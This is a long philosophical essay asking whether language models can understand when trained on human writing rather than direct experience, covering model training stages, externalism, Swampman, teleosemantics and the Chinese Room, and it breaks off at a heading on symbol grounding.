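# Can an AI understand if it learned from the products of human thought and not from the experience behind them?

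## The argument, and how language models are made

A small child can learn the word "hot" when she puts her hand too close to a stove burner, it hurts, and someone says "hot!" The next time, she feels the air above the burner before she reaches. A language model learns the same word from sentences about stoves. It is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further after that. Both the child and the model can warn a visitor not to touch the burner. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether the model understands its warning, and one family of arguments that it doesn't starts from how the model learned.

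People learn to think by dealing with things and with each other, and their writing is a product of that. Two terms make the argument easier to state. A *cognitive product* is something thinking leaves behind, such as a sentence, a proof or a description. *Causal encounter* means dealings in which things act on a learner and respond to what the learner does, as the stove did with the child's hand. The argument then runs:

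1. Human understanding arises from causal encounter.
2. Developers train language models to reproduce the cognitive products of people who have that understanding.
3. Reproducing a product does not reproduce its cause.
4. So language models do not understand.

Versions of this argument appear in several fields, and some stop short of the conclusion. In *The Inversion Thesis*, the blogger gnowgi says that people go from world to body to symbol, while a model starts with the archive of finished symbols and works back toward the world. On this account, a model knows how "cup" relates to "coffee" and "kitchen", while a person knows what a cup is like. But gnowgi calls the thesis "a lens, not a verdict" and denies that it shows models understand nothing.

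The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum makes a developmental version of the argument. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that in children, thinking precedes language and grounds it, so trying to build thinking from patterns in language gets the order backwards. But his view does not fully support premise 1, because he holds that intelligence starts with brains built from the beginning to model the world, and that experience comes after that.

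Philosophers tend to frame this question in terms of *grounding*, meaning whatever connects a system's symbols or inner states to the things they are about. A learner that has only text seems to connect symbols only to other symbols, like someone trying to learn an unfamiliar language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces this worry to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and cites work by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as its best-known recent statement.

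Researchers were almost evenly divided in a 2022 poll cited in Mitchell and Krakauer's *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023). The poll asked people working on language processing whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some nontrivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The sceptics' usual example was the word "tickle", which a model can use without ever having felt one. Mitchell and Krakauer took the open questions to be whether talk of understanding was simply a category error, whether models form anything like human concepts without physical experience, and, if they don't, whether statistical correlation alone could serve the same purpose. The paper considered GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM. Unlike the models described in the poll, the leading models of 2026 no longer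 learn from text alone.

### Three claims inside the argument

The third premise is true if it means that a product can be reproduced without its cause, but doubtful if it means that this is always what happens. A photocopier reproduces a proof without proving anything, but a student who has lost the page and remembers only the main idea may reproduce the proof by proving the theorem again. The true reading therefore supports only the conclusion that models need not understand. Concluding that they do not understand takes another premise, and people add at least three different ones, often without saying which.

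One is the **necessity claim** that nothing understands unless it has a history of causal encounter. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) isolates this claim with the case of an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Sessions with a different person, Alex B., would have left the system in exactly the same inner state, but it has never met Alex B. Anyone who says the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B. is treating history as part of understanding, since nothing in the system's workings or behaviour distinguishes the two patients. If programmers wrote the same inner state directly, with no sessions, the necessity claim implies that the resulting therapist would understand neither patient. No test of what a system can do will refute this claim, so the argument about it has to be philosophical, apart from the factual question of what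 history a given model has.

The more modest **route claim** is that encounter is the only workable way to acquire understanding, though it is no part of what understanding is. An example from Chen and colleagues fits here too. Perhaps the only way to build an inner model of love is to experience love, while the understanding lies in the resulting model and not in the experience. A perfect duplicate of someone who had loved, assembled this morning, would then understand love despite having no history. The necessity claim would be false, but trying to acquire that understanding by reading would still be hopeless. As worded, the route claim is incompatible with the necessity claim, though both could be false.

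The route claim, unlike the necessity claim, is open to ordinary counterexamples, and Lupyan and colleagues (2026) point to some candidates in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*. Many researchers held that learning a language requires prior skill at working out what speakers mean beyond their words. They also thought it requires systematicity, which means that anything able to understand "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". Models show little of either ability before training and acquire both from language. This counts against the view that the two abilities are prerequisites for learning language, but it doesn't settle whether a model can understand heat or love without experiencing them.

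The **evidence claim** is that a system built to imitate speech gives little evidence of understanding by speaking well. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) argues that training already explains why models produce fluent language that mimics human speech, so it would take "extraordinary evidence" to show any deeper cognitive process behind that fluency.

This claim can hold when the other two fail. Suppose a model did come to understand heat from reading. Its advice about stoves would still be very weak evidence of that understanding if a second model, trained on the same sentences but understanding nothing, would have given the same advice. The claim can also fail when the necessity claim holds. Suppose that only creatures with direct experience of the world understand anything, and that every system without it makes revealing mistakes within an hour of conversation about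 kitchens. An hour without such mistakes would then be excellent evidence of understanding.

### How developers train a model

The argument's premise that language models are trained on the products of human thought is a factual claim, and it described their training more completely a few years ago than it does now.

Training begins with *pretraining* on next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the ones before it:

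P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "Careful, the stove is hot" and the model gave "hot" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. If the probability had been 0.6, the penalty would have been about 0.5. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and the process repeats across the whole body of text. Nobody tells the model what a stove is, and it learns things about stoves only because doing so lowered the penalty.

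Commercial developers publish few details, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole process for an open family of models. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. It was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, meaning that software, including other models, had produced them. This stage used most of the computing power.

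After pretraining, a model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. So developers train it further on examples of good responses, and then on *human feedback*, in which people compare the model's answers and training shifts the weights toward the kind they prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who do this kind of preference selection, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The people who compare answers have first-hand experience of things like stoves, and their judgments add something to training other than text to copy.

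*Reinforcement learning* on tasks with checkable results departs further from imitation. In the K2 Team's version, the model acts in a software sandbox, with a search engine, or with a simulated user. A verifier scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded. A program that reads like a good solution gets no credit if it crashes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related process for reasoning, in which models produce a long chain of thought before answering and learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

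*Tool use* works the same way. The model writes a command, such as a search query or code, and the surrounding software runs it and feeds the result back as further input.

Training data has also expanded beyond writing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the audio and video was used only as transcripts, captions or similar text. The summary also lists synthetic data from the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

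The second premise is correct for pretraining on human text. Synthetic text puts the model one step further from any encounter, because it comes from a system that itself learned from products of human thought. Photographs and recordings bring the model closer, because a glowing burner leaves a trace in a picture even if a person chose where to point the camera. But causal encounter requires something that responds to the model's actions, and a picture doesn't. Reinforcement learning provides that response, mostly in software environments. A current model has therefore learned from much more than text, but it has had nothing much like the experience of holding a hand near a hot stove.

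Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the inference that, because developers pretrain a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and so it cannot reason or understand. They find two mistakes in this inference. It ignores later training, which optimises the model for other things. It also treats the training objective as a full description of what the model learned to do. A network might predict text about arithmetic by memorising sums or by adding, and finding out which usually requires examining the trained network as well as how it was trained. The objection applies to arguments that rely on "it only predicts the next word", but it does not apply to the necessity claim, which does not depend on what goes on inside the network.

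### Senses of "understanding"

Some of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. Chen and colleagues suggest always asking "Does S understand T?" and specifying the system S and the target T. A model alone, the same model with web search, and a model together with the person prompting it are different systems. Similarly, the fact that stoves burn skin and the way a burn feels are different targets.

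They then sort accounts of understanding using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On some test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction, while the table's measurements come from real falls and so reflect it. Which program understands falling objects better?

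On a *model-based* account, the answer is EQUATION, because understanding consists in a system's internal structure, and EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. The relevant structure is often a *world model*, which mirrors how some part of the world works and which the system uses to predict or act. On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in performance, and a defender might choose LOOK-UP because of its score. But the defender can also ask about times that are not in the table. Only EQUATION can answer for those times, so an ability-based account that counts new cases can also favor EQUATION.

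One can add an *etiological* requirement to either account, that the model or ability must have come about through the right connection to its target. On this view, an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949" understands something about strawberries partly because it learned from pictures of strawberries. One can also add a *phenomenological* requirement, that the system have some relevant subjective experience.

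Much of the argument depends on which of these accounts one accepts. Someone who thinks understanding is entirely a matter of inner structure, or entirely a matter of ability, has already rejected the necessity claim, because that claim makes understanding depend on how it came about. The route claim is compatible with either view. The evidence claim is strongest on a model-based account, where behaviour is only an indirect sign of inner structure. On an ability-based account, good performance is a sample of the ability itself, though samples can mislead. Chen and colleagues note that a measure becomes poor evidence of understanding once developers have optimised a system for it.

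Philosophers disagree about the phenomenological requirement, which is that understanding needs consciousness. Chen and colleagues report that earlier writers mostly dismissed the idea, but some recent ones find the experience of imagining essential. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth can still gain something from seeing them represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. This may be a deeper understanding of the same fact, or a different kind of understanding that nonconscious beings cannot have.

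Consciousness does not appear in any of the four numbered steps, however, and the argument can succeed or fail without it. This is easy to miss because "tickle" and "hot" are both tied to sensations. A system that feels nothing might still understand that a hot stove blisters skin, melts a plastic spoon and stays dangerous for a while after someone turns it off, while a creature could feel the burn vividly without understanding any of this.

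## The view that thought needs a history of contact with things

The philosopher Hilary Putnam opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant crawling across some sand. Its track happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict anyone.

Unlike the ant, a human artist who makes the same line depicts Churchill, because she means to. But she can mean to depict him only if she can already think about him, so Putnam asked what makes her thoughts be about him. A mental image or a name said silently is another pattern, and no pattern is about Churchill just because of its shape. Putnam's answer is a condition on *reference*, the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat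 Argument* calls this condition a "causal constraint": a term refers to an object only if the two have an appropriate causal connection.

Putnam then applied this argument to a machine. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Putnam imagined a machine that passes a test of this kind. It talks fluently about apples and fields but has no sense organs and no way to act. An apple in front of it doesn't cause it to say "I see an apple", and saying "I am going to buy some apples" doesn't lead it to buy any. Two such machines could keep passing the test with each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that the machine's talk refers to apples no more than the ant's track refers to Churchill.

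The machine's one connection to apples is that its programmers have seen some. Putnam thought this far too weak, since the machine would talk in just the same way if apples ceased to exist. But that can't be the whole reason the machine fails to think about apples, because a woman who had handled them for forty years and then lost all sensation wouldn't notice if they disappeared either, and she could surely still think about them. If she can and the machine can't, the likely reason is her past contact with apples.

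The necessity claim is that nothing understands unless it has a history of causal contact with things. The classic arguments for it are more about meaning than understanding, but they bear on understanding too, because a system whose inner states are about nothing cannot understand stoves. Even a system that has thoughts about stoves may understand them badly.

### Twin Earth and Swampman

Putnam had already argued in 1975 for *externalism*, the view that what words and thoughts mean depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. His main example was Twin Earth, a planet just like this one except that its rivers hold a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. The philosopher Donald Davidson, retelling the example, calls this liquid "twater". A woman on Earth learned the word "water" from water, and her physical double on Twin Earth (ignoring the water in their bodies) learned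 it from twater. When each looks at a glass and says "Here's a glass of water", each is right, but about a different liquid. If someone secretly switched the two women, both would be wrong. Nothing inside them accounts for the difference in meaning, so it must come from the liquid each has dealt with.

Twin Earth does not establish the necessity claim, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another from what makes it about anything at all. Twin Earth bears on the first question, since the woman there does have thoughts, and they are about twater. A defender of the necessity claim has to show that someone with no history of contact would have no thoughts at all.

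Davidson took that step in a 1987 essay, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. But according to Davidson, Swampman does not recognise the friends, "since it never cognized anything in the first place". The sound "house" has no meaning when Swampman makes it, because he did not learn it from houses or from people talking about them. Davidson could not see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

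In a footnote, Davidson allows that a creature whose origin was accidental or artificial could think. He adds that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right causal history, but does not say how much.

Davidson's main argument for externalism starts from how people find out what someone else means, and does not rely on science fiction. If seeing the moon, and nothing else, causes a speaker to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". A child learning a first language and an adult deciphering a foreign one both depend on such connections. Davidson holds that the connections also fix what the words mean. He says that all thought and language must have a foundation in direct historical connections of this sort, though he does not require one for every word, since people can learn "moon" without ever seeing the moon.

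This argument supports the need for a link to things more clearly than the need for a *past* link. An interpreter who met Swampman an hour after the lightning could point at the moon, hear "moon", and build up a translation in the usual way, because Swampman's reactions would be as regular as Davidson's had been. To deny that Swampman's words mean anything, Davidson has to say that the origin of those reactions matters, even when they are exactly the reactions an interpreter would look for.

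Davidson uses sunburn to explain how the past could matter even when it leaves no present trace. Two people can have skin in exactly the same condition, but only one is sunburned, because only one was burned by the sun. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin. In the same way, he argues, a thought can be a state of the brain even though people identify it partly by its causes. This answers the objection that externalism puts thoughts outside the head. It leaves open whether *understanding* is a word like *sunburn*, which specifies a cause, or like *burn*, which covers both people, who hurt equally and need the same treatment.

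Another objection to externalism is that people seem to know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings. If the two women can't tell water from twater, perhaps neither knows what she believes. *Brains in a Vat* raises a version of this objection, arguing that Putnam's account, together with other assumptions in his argument, implies that we cannot know what we mean or think. Davidson replies that a speaker can't be wrong in general about what her own words mean, because they get their meaning from the things she regularly applies them to. She can still be wrong on a particular occasion, as when she takes a white balloon for the moon.

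### What Davidson required of a machine

Davidson returned to these questions in a 1990 essay on Turing's test. He thought a judge reading sensible replies could fairly conclude that they came from knowledge of English and of the world. But that knowledge might belong to the programmer, who understood how words connect to things and gave the machine only connections between words. Davidson therefore proposed bringing the machine into the open, where the judge could watch how its words depended on objects and events they could both perceive.

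Davidson did not think that adding a camera would be enough to give a machine's words meaning. Suppose the machine says "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view. If a person did this, we would reasonably assume that she had learned the word from experience with dogs, but a machine might do it only because someone installed the right program. Davidson compared the machine with a speaker who learned "dog" from animals that look exactly like dogs but belong to another species. She would call a real dog "dog", as anyone would, but she would be mistaken, because her word means the other animals. Davidson concluded that a computer that has never experienced dogs can't mean *dog* by the word, and that there is no reason to think it means anything.

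The comparison helps less than it seems to, because the two cases differ in the same way as Twin Earth and Swampman. The speaker who learned from lookalikes has a different history, so her word has a different meaning. Davidson says the computer's word has no meaning, because the computer has no such history.

Davidson admitted that he could not say exactly what history was needed. In another essay he was more specific, saying that an artefact has thoughts only if it can learn, and has in fact learned, from causal interactions with the world. He also thought it would need a great many beliefs and desires to have even one, and would have to resemble a person enough for people to interpret it. He did not think that being built or being made of silicon would prevent an artefact from having thoughts.

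His clearest examples are about memory and acquaintance. Nobody born after the American Civil War can remember it, however much they have read, and nobody knows a person they have never had any dealings with. Almost everyone would agree, but verbs like "remember" plainly imply past contact, and "think" may not. Kuczynski challenges the argument on this point in *Davidson on Turing*, accepting that some concepts involve a causal tie between a thinker and an object but denying that being rational requires such ties in general. If that is right, a machine might be unable to remember any dogs and still be able to reason.

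### How a history makes mistakes possible

*Teleosemantics* provides a detailed theory of how past contact gives an inner state its content, which Davidson did not offer. On this view, a state represents whatever it was selected or trained to track. The theory also explains how a state can be wrong, which may be the best reason for bringing in history.

The problem arises for the simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. Since a fox caused her "cat" state, the theory implies that the state means "cat or small fox", so Joan has made no mistake. Every apparent error would widen the state's meaning in the same way, which is a problem because a state that could never be false would hardly count as a belief.

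Fred Dretske's solution begins with *indication*. A state R indicates a condition C when C obtains and, given normal background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1:

P(C | R) = 1

Dretske needed more than indication to explain representation, because a representation can be mistaken, while a state can't indicate a condition that is absent. He therefore added learning to his account. The philosopher Stephen Stich explains how an indicator becomes a belief in Dretske's account. Suppose a bird has an inner state that occurs only when a certain edible berry is in view.

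1. At first the state indicates the berry but has no particular effect on what the bird does.
2. The bird pecks at berries and gets food, and this conditioning links the state to pecking.
3. The link forms *because* the state indicates berries. If it had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would not have paid off.
4. Indicating berries is now the state's function, so the state represents berries. Since it also guides behaviour, it counts as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

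Now someone hangs a red bead in the bush, and the state occurs again. It does not indicate a berry, because there isn't one. But its function is still to indicate berries, so the bird has made a mistake. A failed kidney likewise still has the function of filtering blood.

Dretske saw a difficulty with this. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north. In their waters, that direction leads down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Their history fits both descriptions, because the bacteria benefited from finding the mud and found it by following the field.

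Dretske's 1986 remedy was to require more learning. A bird might keep learning new ways to detect berries, by smell one year and by the sound of other birds the next. Berries are what these cues have in common, and there is no fixed list of cues that the bird's internal state could be tracking instead. Philosophers dispute whether this works, and it seems to imply that an animal can't misrepresent things through senses it was born with. Dretske later dropped learning as a general condition for representation, but still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

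Ruth Millikan's theory starts from how an animal uses a signal. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. On the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive, it helped because there was danger nearby at the time, so that is what the slap represents. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* treats monkey alarm calls in the same way. Monkeys run into trees at one call and look up at another, and each call is true when the response to it suits the monkeys' survival.

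Millikan's theory does not require the signal to have been reliable, even during the period that gave it its function. If nine slaps in ten were false alarms, the slap could still mean danger, provided that diving after the real alarms saved enough beavers to keep the practice going. The theory also does not require past contact with each particular thing represented. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar, and the length and direction of the dance vary with the distance and direction of the flowers. Past selection established this general rule, so a dance has a meaning even when it points to a meadow no bee has visited before.

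Teleosemanticists disagree about what some of these signals represent. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Millikan's theory implies that the frog's inner state means "frog food", because snapping helped frogs only when it got them food. Karen Neander's theory implies that it means something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system responds only to those features. Others prefer "fly". Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that it is often vague what "natural selection (or learning)" has selected for, but holds that the vagueness is local and that most contents are fairly definite. That looks optimistic, since theorists who agree about the frog's evolutionary history still disagree about what its inner state represents. But all of them can say that the frog makes some kind of mistake when it snaps at a shadow, which is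 neither a thing nor food.

### Does Swampman refute the theory?

Swampman's heart pumps blood, but it has no function in the sense that most teleosemanticists use, because nothing selected it for pumping. On these theories, his brain states have no functions either, so they represent nothing. When Swampman says that it is raining, he has no belief that could be true or false. Many people find this absurd enough to refute these theories.

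Some defenders accept the result and try to explain why it seems absurd. Neander points out that in nature anything as intricate as an eye has been through selection, so people automatically assign it a function. This habit misleads them about Swampman, whose eyes only look designed. They wrongly assume that his eyes are for seeing, and then that he sees.

Millikan and Neander also argue that intuitions about Swampman are poor evidence of what thought is. In 1700 it was natural to suppose that there could be water that wasn't H₂O, but if water is H₂O, that was never possible. Thought might likewise turn out to require a certain history, as being someone's daughter does. A duplicate of a man's daughter, assembled by lightning, would not be his daughter. So a historical account of thought could be true even though Swampman seems to think. But chemists had strong independent evidence about water,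 and teleosemanticists need similar evidence about thought, for which their best candidate is their explanation of error.

David Papineau grants more to the critics. He accepts that Swampman might have beliefs, but says that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, which has no Swampmen. He concedes that enough actual Swampmen would show the theory to be false. Even if every real thinker has a past, this reply gives up the claim that thought strictly requires one, because it allows that an imaginary creature could think without one.

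Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been actual cases like Swampman. At some point in evolution, a random mutation first gave a creature an inner state that responded to something in its surroundings and led to useful behavior. Its offspring inherited the state and behaved in the same way. On the standard theory, the offspring's state represents something because it has been through selection, but the parent's state does not. Defenders of the theory can't dismiss the parent as fiction, because if representation evolved at all, some such creature must have existed. Peters adds that learning produces a similar case, in which an individual can be physically identical before and after selection.

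The mutant is a better objection to Papineau's reply than to Millikan's and Neander's. Denying content to one new state in a very simple animal is much easier to accept than denying all thought to something that can discuss Kant. But the case does bring out the awkward consequence that a single generation of breeding gives the state content without changing what the state does.

Swampman also raises a question about consciousness. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman will have the experience of seeing red. It will then presumably seem to him that something is red, and this seems to be a mental state with content. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that experience depends only on the present brain, while Neander and Papineau hold that a creature can be conscious without having any states that represent. Both positions have drawbacks, and someone who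 thinks that Swampman plainly sees red has a reason to reject the theory.

A few philosophers explain functions without appealing to the past. On Bence Nanay's account, a state has the function of indicating something if doing so *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's inner states could then have functions from the moment he leaves the swamp, and could also fail to perform them. This threatens the best argument for requiring a history, which was that only a history could explain error. Other philosophers have heavily criticised Nanay's account, so it does not yet refute that argument. But thought requires a history only if every account of this kind fails.

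### Whose history counts

These writers agree that Swampman has the wrong kind of past, but they disagree about what the right kind would be. For Millikan, the state behind a young frog's first snap at a fly already has content, because selection acted on the frog's ancestors. Dretske's 1986 account requires a capacity to learn, so it excludes a frog whose responses were entirely fixed at birth. Davidson would deny that a frog has thoughts at any age, because he holds that thought requires communication, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses.

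If learning can supply the history, as Davidson and Dretske hold, Swampman might begin to have thoughts within days or weeks. If only evolution counted, he would never have a thought, though his descendants might. Most teleosemanticists avoid this result by treating learning as a kind of selection. The case also stipulates that nothing copied Davidson. A machine-made copy would at least descend from something that had learned, and so would duplicated model weights.

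Other externalists hold that what a person's words mean depends partly on their community. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but thought that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. Tyler Burge argued for a broader claim of this kind, and Davidson tests it on himself. He once believed that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis, so when a doctor told him that he had gout, he did not think he had arthritis. On Burge's view, Davidson's word "arthritis" had its usual English meaning because his community used it that way, so his belief that gout was not arthritis was false. If the community had used the word only for the calcium disease, a physically identical Davidson would have had a different belief, and it would have been true.

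Davidson rejects this account. Suppose he and a better-informed friend both say "Carl has arthritis", and someone passes their opinion on to a doctor. A careful messenger would add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson takes this to show that he and his friend did not have quite the same belief. He thinks other people matter because someone must be able to interpret what a speaker says, which is possible even if the speaker does not use words as everyone else does. Burge can reply that the messenger's report was true but misleading without the added detail.

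The dispute affects how much the necessity claim requires. Dretske's bird has its own history of contact with berries, since it pecked at them and they fed it. Millikan's frog has such a history only if its ancestors' contact with things counts as its own. A speaker who learned the word "elm" from others may never have encountered an elm, and depends on people who have. The more a theory counts the history of ancestors or other speakers as relevant, the less it can require of the thinker's own past, and the harder it is to argue that a system trained on other people's words has the wrong kind of history.

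## The view that manipulating symbols is not understanding them

The best-known argument against machine understanding concerns what a computer does while it runs a program, not the machine's past. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) aimed it at "strong AI", his name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger says no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could also give answers of this kind.

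Searle imagined doing the program's work himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they pick out symbols by shape alone.
3. A third batch arrives with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and they call what he hands back answers.
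4. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He also answers questions about stories in English, and these answers look equally good from outside.

Searle understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones, although he has everything that a program could give a computer. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has *syntax*, or rules for handling symbols by their shape, but no *semantics*, or meaning, and it lacks *intentionality*, the property of being about something.

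### The replies

According to the *systems reply*, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

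This answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, no part of him does. But a part can have abilities that the person lacks, as when someone's immune system tells apart two viruses he has never heard of. Some defenders of the reply therefore said that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if this counted as understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since at some level of description it processes information.

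Searle's stomach example is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that all information processing is understanding. But his remark about squiggles describes only what the man knows, and the two sides dispute whether anything else in him knows more. Searle complained that his critics simply insisted that the system understands, but he was also simply insisting that it doesn't. He had more to prove than they did, because he was trying to show that no program could ever be enough for understanding. His critics only need to show that the man's ignorance leaves the question open.

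The man's ignorance is also a poor guide to whether a system as large as a modern model understands. If a model used each of 375 billion weights once per token, a person doing one multiplication a second would need almost 12,000 years to produce a single token. Searle could reply that speed makes no difference in principle, and he may be right, but few people have reliable intuitions about what a process of that size understands.

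The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that the program controls something like seeing, walking and hammering nails. Searle noticed that anyone who says the robot understands but the computer alone doesn't has conceded that understanding is more than symbol manipulation, and that causal relations with the outside world might matter. But he didn't think the camera would help. If he took the place of the robot's computer, some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera, and some that he handed back would move the robot's legs, but he would know none of this and would go on following rules.

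Searle again looks for understanding only in the man, so the systems reply applies here too. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, finds another gap in Searle's argument. Searle can do everything that a text-only program does, because the same program can run on a chip or in a man's head. But following instructions doesn't let him do everything that the robot does, because its camera and legs are not programs. His own lack of understanding therefore doesn't show that the robot lacks it too.

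In another reply, the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He concluded that understanding depends on the brain's *causal powers* rather than the pattern of firing, and that these powers produce understanding much as a plant's chemistry produces sugar. He allowed that other materials might have the same powers, and that engineers might one day build devices that have them. But he never identified the powers, which makes it hard to say whether any given machine has them.

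Searle accepted that behaviour can be evidence of a mind. He said that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to think it had a mind, until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. His position is close to the evidence claim that knowing how a system produces its speech weakens the case for understanding.

### Is understanding like fire or like arithmetic?

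Searle also argued that we have no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand, just as we don't expect a simulated fire to burn anything down or a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet. This argument could be right even if the Chinese Room argument fails.

But simulating some activities is the same as doing them. A program that imitates a clerk adding up a restaurant bill does add up the bill, and the customer can pay the total. A simulated chess player can win a real game. A simulated fire is not a fire, because a fire has to heat and burn things and the simulation only computes numbers that describe the heat. Addition is a relation between numbers, so any process that reliably gets from the numbers to their total is adding.

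Searle argued that a computer asked for 2 plus 2 will print "4" but has no idea that "4" means 4, and that its users supply the interpretation. This seems right about a pocket calculator, which gives a real sum, though few people would say it understands addition. Similarly, a model can give real advice about stoves, good enough to prevent a burn, without showing that it understands stoves.

Whether understanding is more like fire or arithmetic depends on what understanding is. On an ability-based account it is like arithmetic, because a system that can reliably explain, plan and correct mistakes has the ability, however it works. A model-based account gives the same result if a program can have the right inner structure. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that language models duplicate understanding and don't merely simulate it. If understanding requires a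 particular chemistry, or a feeling that only some physical things have, it is more like fire. The fire example shows that a simulation can lack what matters, but applying it to understanding requires first knowing what matters about understanding.

### Wright's objection

The writer Robert Wright thinks that language models refute the Chinese Room argument. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he points out that Searle's rule book only converts one string of shapes into another. A language model, by contrast, learns to represent each word by a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with thousands of dimensions. Wright gives a simplified map that plots animals by deadliness and speed, with the rattlesnake at (8, 3), the scorpion at (5, 2) and the tiger at (10, 10). Words with similar meanings end up near each other, so Wright says that models have semantics.

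Wright leaves consciousness aside and defines understanding as using structures that work like the ones the human brain uses when it understands. He claims only that models have some of these structures. He answers the objection that the map connects words only to other words by saying that newer models also take in images and can name an apple held up to a phone camera.

Searle had a response to each part of this in 1980. He meant his argument to cover any program. He could have Wright's numbers in his rule book and do the multiplications by hand without ever finding out that some of them had to do with tigers. The phone camera is a version of the robot reply, which Searle had also addressed. So Wright goes too far in declaring the argument dead.

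But the map does strengthen the systems reply. Searle said the only reason to think something in the room understood Chinese was that the right answers came out. There is a second reason if the process that produces the answers contains a structure that tracks how fast and how deadly animals are, and the answers depend on it. Wright chose the labels on his axes himself, so his map can't show whether trained networks contain such structures. Researchers have to examine the networks to find out.

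### The symbol grounding problem

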